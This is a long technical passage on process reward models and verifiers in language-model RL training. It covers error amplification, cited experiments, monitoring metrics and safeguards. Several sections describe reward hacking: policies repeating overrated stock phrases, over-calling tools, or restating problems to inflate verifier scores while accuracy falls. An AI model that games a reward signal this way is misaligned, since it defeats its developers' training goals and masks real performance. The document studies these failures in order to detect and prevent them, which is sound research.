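$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{g}\Big[\sum_h \varepsilon(s_h,g_h)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\,\varepsilon(s_h,a)\Big].$$

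An error now adds to the shortfall only if the policy visits the prefix, and only to the extent that the verifier overrates the chosen step more than the steps the prover would take. If the verifier overrates every step by 0.05, the shortfall is zero. If the difference in overrating is 0.1 at one step in ten and zero elsewhere, a ten-step solution loses at most 0.1. The average error on visited prefixes is therefore a much better guide to the shortfall than the maximum error.

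However, developers usually measure that average on prefixes like those in the verifier's training data, and a trained policy writes different ones. Kakade and Langford's 2002 analysis of cautious policy updates and the 2021 theory of policy gradients by Agarwal and colleagues both address this mismatch. Their guarantees include a factor for how much more often the policy of interest visits a state than that state appears in the data. If the new policy writes some prefixes up to 500 times as often as the old one, the verifier's average error on the new policy's prefixes can be up to 500 times as large.

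For example, suppose one opening step in 1,000 is a stock phrase that the verifier overrates by 0.5, and its errors on all other openings average 0.01 in size. The overall average error is then only 0.0105. If the phrase lowers the chance of success by 0.3 for both the prover and the base policy, the verifier scores it 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 above the alternatives. With α = 5, its weight in the update exceeds theirs by 5 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.7. Under the idealised natural-gradient update with a learning rate of 0.1, the log-odds of the phrase grow by 0.07 per update.

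| Update | Share of solutions with the phrase | Average size of the error | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| 50 | 3% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 52% | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 150 | 97% | 0.49 | 0.29 |

By update 50, accuracy has fallen by one percentage point, which a test on 500 problems would probably miss because its standard error is about two points. Over the next 50 updates, accuracy falls by 15 points. This collapse is sudden even though the verifier stays the same, because the policy finds the verifier's error and then repeats it.

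Here the verifier was already wrong about the phrase before training. It may also become less accurate as the text grows less familiar. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) expect a verifier's accuracy on a prefix to depend on how far the prefix is from the verifier's training distribution.

### Amplification during generation

The most precise account of how verifier errors grow with length concerns generation, where the model and the verifier both stay fixed. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an algorithm that writes a text one step at a time. It picks each step with probability proportional to the base model's probability for that step times the verifier's score for the resulting prefix. If the scores are exact, the algorithm produces only correct texts, in the same relative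 proportions as the base model.

In their multiplicative error model, each score lies within a factor of $1+\varepsilon_V$ of the true value. In their first example, the base model picks the tokens a, b and c with equal probability, and a text is correct if it contains no c. The right output is therefore a random string of a's and b's. The verifier overrates every prefix that ends in a by the factor $1+\varepsilon_V$.

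With $\varepsilon_V$ = 0.1, the algorithm picks $a$ with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. This excess is hard to notice in ten tokens, but it adds up because it has the same direction at every position. The total variation distance between the actual and correct distributions is about 0.06 for 10 tokens, 0.19 for 100 and 0.55 for 1,000. Every text is still correct, so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

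In the second example, the scores are right but arrive one step late, when the algorithm can no longer act on them. A correct sampler would choose 1 over 0 about 73% of the time, but the late score is the same for both tokens, so the algorithm chooses between them with equal probability.

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, VGB, is an algorithm that can delete its last step. At each move, it either adds a step, with probability proportional to the base model's probability for that step times the new prefix's score, or deletes the last one, with probability proportional to the current prefix's score. If the verifier overrates a prefix, VGB enters it too often but also backs out of it too often, and the two effects cancel. In the long run, the only score that affects how often a finished text appears is its own. If that score comes from an exact outcome check, the finished texts have the right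 distribution, regardless of errors in the scores of earlier prefixes.

Errors along the way still slow the algorithm down. The number of moves needed grows roughly with $H^2(1+\varepsilon_V)^4$, and the algorithm may have to run on the order of $H$ times before it stops on a finished text. In an experiment on writing test cases for Python functions, VGB reproduced the correct distribution of lengths better than step-by-step sampling, with an error of 70 versus 92, but showed no clear advantage for the types of test. It also needed more computation in most of the experiments.

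These guarantees don't carry over to training. VGB can undo a choice by deleting a token, but an update that makes an overrated step more likely stays in the policy's parameters until later updates reverse it. Errors still grow in the same way, because small errors in the same direction add up when nothing later corrects them. Only the exact outcome check at the end is independent of these errors. Summing the advantages through to the true outcome removes intermediate errors in a similar way, but the PAV rule does not.

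Two of the theoretical results also help developers judge a learned verifier. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a small additive error does not guarantee that any efficient algorithm can sample well. An estimate of 0.011 for a true value of 0.001 is off by only 0.01, but it is eleven times the true value, and on hard problems most values are this small. They also show that step-by-step sampling does not amplify errors if the verifier is consistent, meaning that its scores are the exact values for some other reward. A consistent verifier's score for a prefix equals the average of its scores for the possible next prefixes. Fitting a verifier to separate labels does not enforce this, but developers can check it for a PAV by sampling next steps from the prover, without completing any solutions.

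Errors also build up over long solutions when a training program sums raw scores. If ten scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the verifier makes the same error of 0.1 on all ten, the sum is off by 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives this accumulation as the reason PURE replaces the sum with the minimum.

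### A fixed prover and a moving one

A verifier can become less accurate during training because the prefixes change or because their true values change. With a fixed prover, only the prefixes change.

If the base policy is its own prover, training also changes the values. In the equations example, the weak base policy finished correctly 4% of the time after elimination and 1% of the time after the false claim. If training raises these figures to 60% and 10%, the true gap between the two steps becomes 0.50. A verifier that was exact at the start still estimates the gap as 0.03, so it is now wrong even about text it was trained on.

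Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, refits the verifier in rounds as the policy changes. The policy is a 3-billion-parameter model that carries out household tasks in a text game. In each round, the current policy plays 10,000 games, a verifier learns the policy's Q-values from the results, and the policy then trains against that verifier. The success rate on new games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds. Within each round it rose and then levelled off, which Choudhury attributes to the policy exploiting the verifier outside its training distribution, and refitting the verifier allowed further progress.

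Setlur and colleagues instead kept both the prover and the PAV fixed. They used fine-tuned Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters as provers, and the policy in training overtook both within a few updates. Even so, they found that a fixed PAV continued to help, and that the weaker 2-billion-parameter prover worked better for policies of both sizes.

This fits the formula for a single update, under which a weaker prover can still help if the steps that are better for it are also better for the base policy. The target also stays fixed, so the PAV's estimates don't go out of date for prefixes like those in its training data. The seed solutions in that data came from a prover closely related to the initial policy, so the policy probably produced many such prefixes early in training.

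The result doesn't show that the PAV remained accurate, because the outcome reward was also part of the signal and could have compensated for growing verifier error. A fixed prover may also become a poor guide even if the PAV estimates the prover's advantages perfectly. Suppose the policy learns to make a substitution from which it can finish the solution but the prover cannot. The substitution might raise the policy's chance of success by 0.2 and lower the prover's by 0.2, and with α = 5 the update would discourage it.

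Updating the prover would remove this disagreement, and Setlur and colleagues expect it would increase the benefit, but they could not run the experiment. It would also change the advantages the PAV is trained to predict, so the PAV would need new labels. At 6 million completions per training set, frequent relabelling would take a lot of compute. One compromise is to change the prover only when its advantages no longer correlate with the policy's.

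### Signs of reward hacking during a run

The clearest sign that a policy is exploiting its verifier is a process reward that rises while the outcome reward falls. In one of Choudhury's runs, with a verifier trained on 10,000 games, the success rate fell from 82% to 70% after 400 updates while the process reward on validation data continued to rise. He also trained several verifiers on different parts of the data, hoping that their scores would diverge once the policy began to exploit one of them, but all the scores rose together. Verifiers with the same architecture and similar data can make the same errors, so agreement among them is weak evidence that a score is right.

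This sign can disappear under the PAV rule. If the last value comes from the answer key, the process rewards of a complete solution add up to $R-f_0$, where $f_0$ is the score of the problem before any steps. On a fixed set of problems with a fixed verifier, this total can't rise while accuracy falls. But an overrated early step can still earn a positive reward, which a large negative reward at the last step offsets. The policy learns to repeat the early step because each step's weight contains only its own reward. Developers can check for this by plotting the process reward separately for early steps and for the last one. If the early rewards rise while the last one falls, the verifier is probably overrating the early steps.

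The form of the solutions often changes too. PURE's policies ended up producing polite phrases, one-step solutions or long repetitions, and Setlur and colleagues' policies trained on raw values restated the problem. Responses can become longer or shorter, so an alarm for long responses alone would miss some of these failures.

Repeating the calibration test on current prefixes is more direct. Selecting for high scores normally creates some gap between the verifier's scores and the success rate of fresh completions. If 16 candidate steps are equally good and the verifier's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the verifier overrates the highest-scoring step by 0.18 on average. A gap that widens during training is more worrying, because it suggests the policy is moving towards text the verifier overrates.

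*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that false positives (overrated steps) matter most because a policy can learn to exploit them, while false negatives (underrated steps) mainly force the system to explore more. The paper proves that when a verifier is used to choose among many finished solutions, false positives limit accuracy no matter how many samples are drawn, while false negatives mostly increase the number of samples needed. This difference is smaller in training, because a policy that stops writing an underrated step also stops collecting evidence that the step works.

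A second verifier can help if it is different enough from the first. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained one policy to maximise the product of the step scores from a Qwen verifier. On difficult problems, its solutions scored 0.51 with that verifier and 0.03 with Math-Shepherd, an older verifier not used in training. Solutions from a policy trained with their own method scored 0.20 and 0.14 respectively. Both policies solved fewer than 2% of these problems, so the outcome reward could hardly have distinguished them.

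Published accuracies can hide reward hacking. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports results from the end of training or, if hacking occurred, from the last saved checkpoint before it. One of three runs with Qwen2.5-7B failed before its first checkpoint, so the average covers the other two. This is a reasonable way to compare how much different rewards can improve a policy, but it doesn't show how likely a run is to fail.

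### A process reward that helped until update 30

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (October 2026), Zhao, Cao and Hu followed such a failure from start to finish. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates to edit film trailers. The model inspected footage with software tools over dozens of turns and then submitted its work. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each turn to provide the process reward. The outcome reward came from automatic checks and, for some tasks, from a different judge model.

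With a process weight of 0.5 throughout, the process reward rose steadily but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The policy kept inspecting footage and calling tools, and often used up its budget before submitting anything. In another run, Zhao and colleagues kept the weight at 0.5 until update 20, then reduced it to zero by update 30.

| | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed process weight | Decayed process weight |
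|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Score on the longest tasks | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Turns per attempt | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Attempts cut off by a budget | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

The fixed weight still helped on the longest tasks, which involve sound and transitions, but it lowered the score for choosing trailer shots to 0.482, below the untrained model's 0.657. With the decayed weight, most of the advantage over outcome training came from the longest tasks. The average on the three shorter kinds was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome training.

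Zhao and colleagues suggest that the process reward first helped the policy learn useful habits, such as looking at the footage, and later led it to overuse them. The figures fit this explanation. The process reward compared each turn only with the same-numbered turn in other attempts, which removed any fixed bonus for taking another turn. The increase in length therefore probably came from the judge's tendency to score certain actions highly.

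The researchers chose the period for reducing the weight after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong, so another task would need its own schedule. They tested each final model four times, which reduces noise in the scores but doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The judge assessed the quality of turns instead of predicting success, so the study supports reducing the process weight in general more than it supports any particular schedule for a PAV.

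### Safeguards and their evidence

**Lowering or decaying α.** In the stock-phrase example, the phrase gains probability only if 0.2α is greater than 0.3, so any α below 1.5 would have prevented the collapse. A lower α also weakens correct guidance, which a weak policy needs most at the start. Decaying α keeps the early benefit, but it has to happen early enough. If α drops to zero at update 50, the phrase is in only 3% of solutions. If it drops at update 130, the phrase is in 90% of them, and the outcome reward takes 73 updates to bring that down to 50%, because the log-odds fall by 0.03 per update, less than half the speed at which they rose.

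**Refreshing the verifier.** Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, argue that training against a fixed reward model eventually leads to reward hacking because the policy's outputs change. Their method, PRIME, updates the verifier on every batch. It avoids step labels by training a second language model only on whether complete responses are correct. The reward for token $y_t$ is

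$$r(y_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\phi}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\phi}$ is the second model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model and β sets the scale. A token earns a positive reward if the second model finds it more probable than the reference model does.

PRIME reached the same training reward as outcome training with 40% as many updates. In a direct comparison, a verifier trained on 500,000 extra responses and then kept fixed became less accurate as the policy trained, while verifiers updated on the policy's own responses became more accurate. The best results came from a verifier that started as a copy of the initial policy, with no separate training beforehand.

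This is good evidence for refreshing a verifier, but only indirect evidence about PAVs. Cui and colleagues measured accuracy on whole responses. PRIME also sums the token rewards over the rest of the response. Without discounting, that sum equals the score of the whole response minus a number that depends only on the prefix, so on average the policy learns mostly from a refreshed score for the complete response. Refreshing a PAV would require new completions from intermediate prefixes, which take far more compute than one correctness label per response.

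VeriGate gives the outcome check priority by using process rewards only when every sampled solution to a problem is wrong. GRPO learns by comparing solutions to the same problem, so it has nothing to learn from when they all fail. This happens often on hard problems. If a policy succeeds 5% of the time, all eight of its attempts fail 66% of the time. The table shows accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on two of the six benchmarks.

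| Training signal | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 39.8 | 15.1 |
| Product of step scores only | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| Product of step scores, only when all attempts fail | 39.6 | 25.3 |
| Separate step rewards only | 34.0 | 7.2 |
| Separate step rewards, only when all attempts fail (VeriGate) | 41.6 | 27.7 |

Giving priority to the outcome check prevented most of the damage. The gain over outcome training is less certain. Agrawal and colleagues report an average relative improvement of about 20%, but absolute accuracy rose by 3 points across the six benchmarks, and AMC accounts for about 70% of that. Dr. GRPO, a different outcome-only method, scored 44.4 on MATH-500.

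VeriGate also relies on the verifier where it may be least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues' plots show that the verifier's scores match correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problems. They prove that adding the same constant to every summed reward for a problem doesn't change the update, but this doesn't cover a bonus for each step. Raising every step score by 0.1 adds 1.0 to the summed reward at the first step of a ten-step solution but only 0.1 at the last, so the policy could still gain from writing more steps.

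Many developers keep the current policy close to a reference policy by subtracting a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence between the two policies. Choudhury uses the previous round's policy as the reference because the latest verifier learned from that policy's games. He relates this to Kakade and Langford's approach of keeping each new policy close to the last. If the verifier stays fixed, the better reference is the policy whose prefixes most resemble the verifier's training data, which is usually the starting policy.

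The penalty limits how far an exploit can spread. At the optimum, if a step's reward exceeds the alternatives by 0.7, its odds grow by a factor of $e^{0.7/\beta}$. With β = 0.1, the stock phrase would grow from 0.1% to 52% of solutions, and with β = 0.2 only to 3%. But the penalty would hold back a useful rare step with the same reward just as much, because it applies equally to real progress and verifier error. Choudhury's objective included such a penalty, but reward hacking still occurred in his run with 10,000 games.

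The evidence is strongest for keeping an exact outcome reward in the training signal and letting it take over, either on problems where it is informative or later in the run. Refreshing the verifier addresses the cause more directly but takes more compute for a PAV. A distance penalty can slow a collapse, which gives the developer more time to notice it.

### What to log during training

Developers with an answer key can monitor most of the warning signs with little extra computation. The first four measurements below use either solutions that training already produces or a small held-out test, so developers can take them every 10 updates. The others need extra sampling, so they are better taken about every 50 updates.

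- **Held-out accuracy**, from the answer key alone, on the same 500 problems each time. Using the same problems makes small changes easier to detect.
- **Process reward by position**, with separate averages for the first few steps, the middle steps and the last step.
- **Verifier score on finished solutions minus their accuracy.** The true value of a finished solution is 0 or 1 under any policy, so this difference is the verifier's average error at the end of a solution, and measuring it takes no rollouts. It says little about errors at earlier prefixes.
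- **Form of the solutions**: number of steps, tokens per step, repeated text, and the shares that are empty or cut off. The developer should also read a few of the solutions with the highest process rewards.
- **Gap to fresh rollouts.** For 200 steps from current solutions, the developer samples 20 completions by the prover before the step and 20 after it, and subtracts the resulting advantage from the verifier's estimate. This takes 8,000 completions and measures the average gap with a standard error of a little over 0.01.
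- **Covariance between the verifier's estimated advantages and the policy's own advantages**, measured with separate completions by the base policy. If the gap to fresh rollouts is small but this covariance is falling, the prover is becoming a poor match.
- **Distance from the starting policy**, as a KL divergence, together with the average score from a second verifier of a different type.

One measurement is not enough to show that a policy is exploiting the verifier, because accuracy can fall by chance and solutions can grow longer when the policy learns to check its work. If held-out accuracy falls at two consecutive checks while either early process rewards or the gap to fresh rollouts rises, the developer can set α to zero and return to the last checkpoint before the fall. The developer can then continue training on outcome rewards while labeling prefixes from the current policy to refit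 the verifier. Before restoring the process reward, the developer should test the refitted verifier on the solutions that exploited the old one.

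## Choosing between a learned verifier, fresh rollouts and outcome reward alone

A developer who has an answer key can train on the outcome reward alone, estimate each step's value from completions sampled during training, or train a verifier in advance. For some tasks, a program can also judge each step exactly. The experiments below compare two or three of these options at a time, and none measures how much worse a PAV performs because of its own errors.

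### PAV training on Gemma 2B and 9B

Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH, once with the outcome reward alone and once with a PAV's advantages added. Both runs started from the same policy, which they had fine-tuned on its own correct solutions.

| | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Process weight α | 5 | 3 |
| Length of training | 10,000 updates | 5,000 updates |
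| Accuracy with the PAV, three runs | 25.73% to 25.85% | 55.61% to 55.89% |
| Gain over the starting policy | 11 points | 15 points |
| Gain over outcome reward alone | over 7 points | about 6 points |
| Updates needed to match outcome training | one sixth | one fifth |

(The main text of the paper gives a gain of over 7 points for both models, but the appendix and the conclusion give 6 for the larger one.)

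The three runs differ by less than 0.3 points, so luck in training probably doesn't explain the gains, but the researchers report repeated runs only for the PAV. All the runs also share one set of 500 test problems. A different set could move each accuracy by about two points, which matters more for the 9B result. The exact process weight α matters less, since any value between 1.5 and 5.5 beat outcome reward alone.

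The PAV also kept the policy's solutions more varied. When the 2B policy made up to 128 attempts at each problem, the chance that at least one was correct was over 7 points higher with PAV training than with outcome training. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-trained policy did worse than the original fine-tuned model. Setlur and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration, because a PAV can reward a useful step in a solution that fails.

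The 2B prover worked better than the 9B one, so the researchers tried to improve the stronger 9B prover by discounting its success according to the number of steps it still needed. A step that shortened the remaining work would then earn a reward. The discounted 9B prover still did worse than the undiscounted 2B prover. The researchers attribute this to a strong prover's tendency to ignore the partial solution and start its own, which takes about the same number of steps from any prefix.

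These results show that a learned verifier can be accurate enough to help. No run in the experiment used exact advantages, so we can't tell how much better they would have been. Setlur and colleagues list the PAV's fitting errors among the remaining problems.

A close substitute for the missing run would have been feasible. With the PAV, the 2B policy needed about 1,700 updates to match outcome training, or 53,000 solutions at 32 per update. Sampling 20 fresh completions from the prover after each step, with ten steps per solution, would take about 11 million completions, less than twice the 6 million used to label the verifier's training data. The fresh estimates would be noisy but correct on average, so comparing the two runs would show roughly how much the verifier's recurring errors hurt training.

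### Fresh rollouts in place of a value network

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared learned predictions with fresh rollouts for estimating a policy's own values. Their method, VinePPO, replaces the predictions of PPO's value network with the average return of nine fresh rollouts from each prefix and leaves everything else unchanged. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

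The reference values for checking the estimates come from 256 completions sampled from each prefix. The table gives the results for the 7B model on MATH.

| | Value network | Fresh rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates within 0.05 of the reference | rises to 65% during training | 70% to 90% |
| Finding the best of five next steps | near chance for most of training | high accuracy throughout |
| Error towards the end of a solution | grows | shrinks |

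The network did reasonably well on the usual measure of training, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in returns across tasks, but it could barely rank competing steps.

Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the network memorises early steps, which resemble its training data, and fails to generalise to the more varied steps that follow. Rollouts become more accurate at later steps because the policy's remaining choices are more predictable.

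An estimate from nine rollouts is still imprecise at prefixes where the outcome is uncertain. If the true value is 0.5, the closest estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, and both are off by more than 0.05. The high share of accurate estimates must therefore come mostly from prefixes where the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO and four simpler methods on both models and both datasets. The gap was larger on MATH, which has the harder problems. VinePPO also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy. Increasing the number of rollouts from one to three, and then to nine, improved the results each time.

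The comparison shows that better value estimates can improve training, but a PAV could be much more accurate than these value networks. A value network learns from the final result of each training solution, which amounts to one completion per prefix, while a PAV learns from 20. The value network also has to estimate values for a policy that changes with every update, while a PAV's prover stays fixed.

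### The same average update with less noise

When the prover is the policy itself, its advantages don't change the average direction of the update. Setlur and colleagues make this argument against earlier process rewards, but it also applies to VinePPO, because VinePPO's average gradient is the gradient of the expected outcome reward.

The argument concerns only the average, so lower variance could still help. We can calculate the variance of each kind of signal in the equations example with three opening steps. The table scales every signal to an average of 0.12.

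| Weight on the first step | Variance |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward minus the exact value | 0.046 |
| Own advantage, one rollout before and one after the step | 0.106 |
| Own advantage, nine rollouts before and nine after | 0.016 |
| Outcome reward minus the exact value, plus 5 × exact own advantage | 0.005 |
| Exact own advantage | 0.004 |

The estimated advantage is noisier than the outcome reward with a good baseline when each point gets a single rollout, but with nine rollouts its variance is about a third as large. VinePPO's results suggest that this kind of reduction helps in practice.

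The fourth row of the table is also relevant to the PAV results. It represents an error-free PAV with α = 5 that uses the policy itself as its prover, and its relative variance is about one-eighth of that with outcome reward alone.

For Gemma 2B, the best prover was an earlier version of the same policy. Its advantages were probably close to the policy's own at the start of training, so part of the sixfold speed-up may come from lower noise instead of new information from the prover. A larger effective learning rate is a less likely explanation, because the runs used Adam, which largely cancels any constant rescaling of the gradient. A control run with a PAV for the current policy's own advantages would help to separate the effect of lower noise from that of the prover's information.

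Reducing variance helps little when there is almost no signal to estimate. If a policy succeeds from a prefix 1% of the time, a batch of nine rollouts will contain no successes 91% of the time. A stronger prover is more useful in that case.

### Step judgements from a program

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, avoided learned verifiers by choosing games that a program can solve. They trained Qwen3-4B on three of them:

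- **Sokoban**, in which the player pushes three boxes to their targets on a 7 × 7 grid. A search finds every first move that lies on a shortest solution.
- **Sudoku** with 40 blank cells. The program knows the solution and prefers correct entries in cells that the current grid already determines, or otherwise in those with the fewest options.
- **Minesweeper** on a 5 × 5 board with five mines. The program calculates the probability of a mine in each cell from the visible clues, without looking at the hidden board.

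A move the program prefers earns +1, any other legal move earns 0, and an illegal move earns −1. In Sudoku, a wrong digit also earns −1. At each position, the policy proposes four moves. The method compares their rewards and trains on all four, unless the rewards are all equal. It then plays one of the highest-scoring moves to reach the next position.

| Success rate (%) | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
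|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 12.2 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| Fresh rollouts (VinePPO) | 6.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Step judgements | 28.4 | 80.6 | 32.6 |
| The program itself | 100.0 | 100.0 | 78.6 |

Step judgements were clearly the best signal in all three games. Fresh rollouts did worse than outcome reward, unlike in the mathematics experiments. One likely reason is that the starting policy almost never won. At a success rate of 5%, the three rollouts used at each position would all fail 86% of the time, so most estimated advantages would be 0. Kazemnejad and colleagues used nine rollouts and started from models they had already fine-tuned on the training problems.

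Yuan and colleagues then degraded the judgements in Sokoban by flipping each legal move's label between +1 and 0 with a fixed probability, independently of the other moves.

| Signal in Sokoban | Success rate (%) | Share of the gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact judgements | 28.4 | 100% |
| 20% of labels flipped | 14.6 | 41% |
| 40% of labels flipped | 16.8 | 50% |
| Outcome reward alone | 12.2 | 30% |

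Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing verifier error directly, because the task and training method stay the same and only the quality of the judgements changes. Flipping a fifth of the labels removed more than half of the benefit. The slightly better result at 40% is probably due to chance. The spread of about 3.5 points in each corrupted result comes from testing one trained model repeatedly, so it doesn't include differences between training runs.

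If a label flips with probability $p$, the average difference in reward between a preferred move and another legal move shrinks from 1 to $1-2p$, which is 0.6 at 20% and 0.2 at 40%. The labels also determine which move the policy plays, so flipped labels lead it to practise on worse positions. If 30% of the proposed moves are good and the rest are legal but worse, the method plays a good move 76% of the time with exact labels, 55% with 20% of labels flipped, and 38% with 40% flipped.

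A learned verifier that misjudges 20% of moves could do more harm than these random flips because its errors may recur. Recurring errors can change the direction of the average gradient as well as shorten it. Independent flips only shorten it, so more training could recover some of the loss.

Yuan and colleagues prove a bound that covers both cases. For yes-or-no judgements and a fixed distribution of positions, the error in the average gradient is at most $G\bar\epsilon$, where $\bar\epsilon$ is the share of sampled moves that the verifier misjudges and $G$ is the largest possible length of $\nabla\log\pi$. They add that the error can approach this limit when the misjudged moves all push the parameters in the same direction.

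The size of the loss in Sokoban doesn't transfer directly to a PAV. A PAV gives graded scores, and a small error in a score is less serious than a reversed label. A PAV also estimates an advantage, which the programs do not. The Sokoban program rewards moves that shorten the remaining solution, so a legal detour earns 0 even if the puzzle is still solvable and an expert prover's chance of success would not change. In this respect the program is more like the discounted prover. Rewarding shorter solutions works in Sokoban because a solver has to continue from the current position of the boxes, while a strong language model can ignore a poor partial solution and start again.

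When no program can judge steps exactly, a stronger model may be able to supply useful judgements. Yuan and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks that require tool use. At each point in a conversation, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had access to hidden information about the task and its solution, proposed three reference actions. The policy, Qwen3-8B, earned +1 for matching one of them. These judgements were imperfect, because a good action missing from the three references earned 0.

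On held-out airline tasks, the policy trained on imperfect judgements succeeded in 46.4% of trials, compared with 34.8% after outcome training. On held-out retail tasks, the figures were 55.3% and 43.4%. In telecom, which was absent from training, it succeeded in 22.5% of single trials, compared with 20.2% for the untrained model, but the share of tasks solved in all three trials was lower, at 4.4% compared with 7.0%. Imperfect judgements can therefore work better than outcome reward on familiar kinds of task, but the evidence for transfer to new kinds is weak.

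### Whether outcome rewards are harder to learn from

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares two kinds of data in theory. Both consist of $n$ solutions of $H$ steps, written by a fixed policy. One dataset records the true reward of every step, and the other records only the total reward for each solution. The paper shows how to recover step rewards from the totals by fitting a model whose step rewards add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible, then using its predictions as the missing rewards.

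With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated average reward of any policy π is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward models, and $C$ measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all states and steps, of the probability that π takes the step to the probability that the policy that generated the data takes it. The theorem assumes that the true reward model is among the candidates, that the solutions are independent samples, and that the total reward lies between 0 and 1.

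Learning from step rewards also takes a number of samples proportional to $C$. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome data are statistically no harder to learn from, up to a factor that is polynomial in $H$. They had to rule out that the number of samples depends on how often π writes each *whole* solution, which would be much worse. If π is twice as likely to take each of ten steps, it is 1,024 times as likely to write the whole solution. When many solutions pass through the same states, $C$ can be far smaller than this whole-solution ratio.

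Three features of the setting limit what this means for language models:

- A prefix contains all the earlier steps, so different solutions never meet again at the same state. Coverage of single steps is then as demanding as coverage of whole solutions, as Jia and colleagues note for models that generate text token by token. Outcome data are still no harder to learn from, but both kinds of data may require an enormous number of samples.
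- The polynomial factor can be large. An error proportional to $H^{3/2}$ means that the required number of samples grows with $H^3$, which is 1,000 for ten steps. This is an upper bound, and the real cost may be lower.
- In a mathematics problem with only a final-answer reward, the true reward of every earlier step is 0. The two datasets then contain the same information. A PAV's labels come from millions of additional completions, which this comparison leaves out.

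The theorem is therefore a good reason not to assume that step labels are necessary, but it can't establish whether a PAV is worth the resources it requires.

Jia and colleagues also prove that the exact advantages of *any* policy μ are an optimal process reward. By the performance difference lemma, a policy's expected total advantage equals its success rate minus that of μ. Since μ is fixed, the policy with the highest total also has the highest success rate.

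For estimated advantages, let $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ be their mean squared error on the verifier's data, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ be how far the trained policy falls short of the highest possible total estimated reward. The policy's success rate is then below the best possible one by at most

$$2H\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}}+\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}.$$

The square root turns the squared error back into an ordinary error. The factor of 2 accounts for the possibility that the verifier may both underrate the best policy and overrate the trained one. In this bound, $C$ has to cover every possible policy, including one that always writes a particular rare solution.

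With $C$ = 1 and $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ = 0, this bound has the same form as the earlier worst-case bound of 2Hε, which was already too loose to be useful. For the tree with three choices at each of ten steps, $C$ is at least 59,049, the number of possible solutions. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would then require a typical error below about 0.00002. No practical verifier could achieve that, and the successful Gemma runs show that it isn't necessary.

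This theorem also doesn't match the PAV update. Jia and colleagues describe the PAV method as ordinary reinforcement learning with estimated advantages as the step rewards, which means summing them over the solution. The PAV rule doesn't sum them, so the theorem doesn't show that the rule as used leads to the best policy or gets there faster.

The bound is too pessimistic when a developer sums a PAV's estimates and takes the last value from the answer key. The PAV's errors cancel in that sum, but the bound also has to cover reward models whose errors don't.

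Jia and colleagues prove that Q-values lack the guarantee that advantages have. They construct a task in which the policy with the highest total Q-value loses at least a third of the maximum possible reward. This supports the case against raw values, but it doesn't fully explain the collapses seen in practice. With exact values, a fixed number of steps and only a final reward, a correct finish always adds 1 to the total and every step after a fatal mistake adds 0, so the highest total would still belong to a correct solution. Language-model training doesn't meet the first two conditions, because scores contain errors and solutions vary in length.

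### What each option costs

The number of updates is a poor measure of total compute because it excludes preparing the verifier. A rough count of operations for Gemma 2B uses the common rule of about 2 operations per parameter to process or generate a token and about 6 to train on it. The count assumes solutions averaging 256 tokens, prefixes half as long, and a 2B prover. It includes the value function that Setlur and colleagues trained as a baseline and the reference model for the KL penalty.

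| Work for Gemma 2B | Operations |
|---|---|
| Outcome training, 10,000 updates | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| PAV training to the same accuracy, about 1,700 updates | 0.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Labelling 300,000 prefixes with 20 completions each | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Training the 9B verifier | 4.4 × 10¹⁸ |

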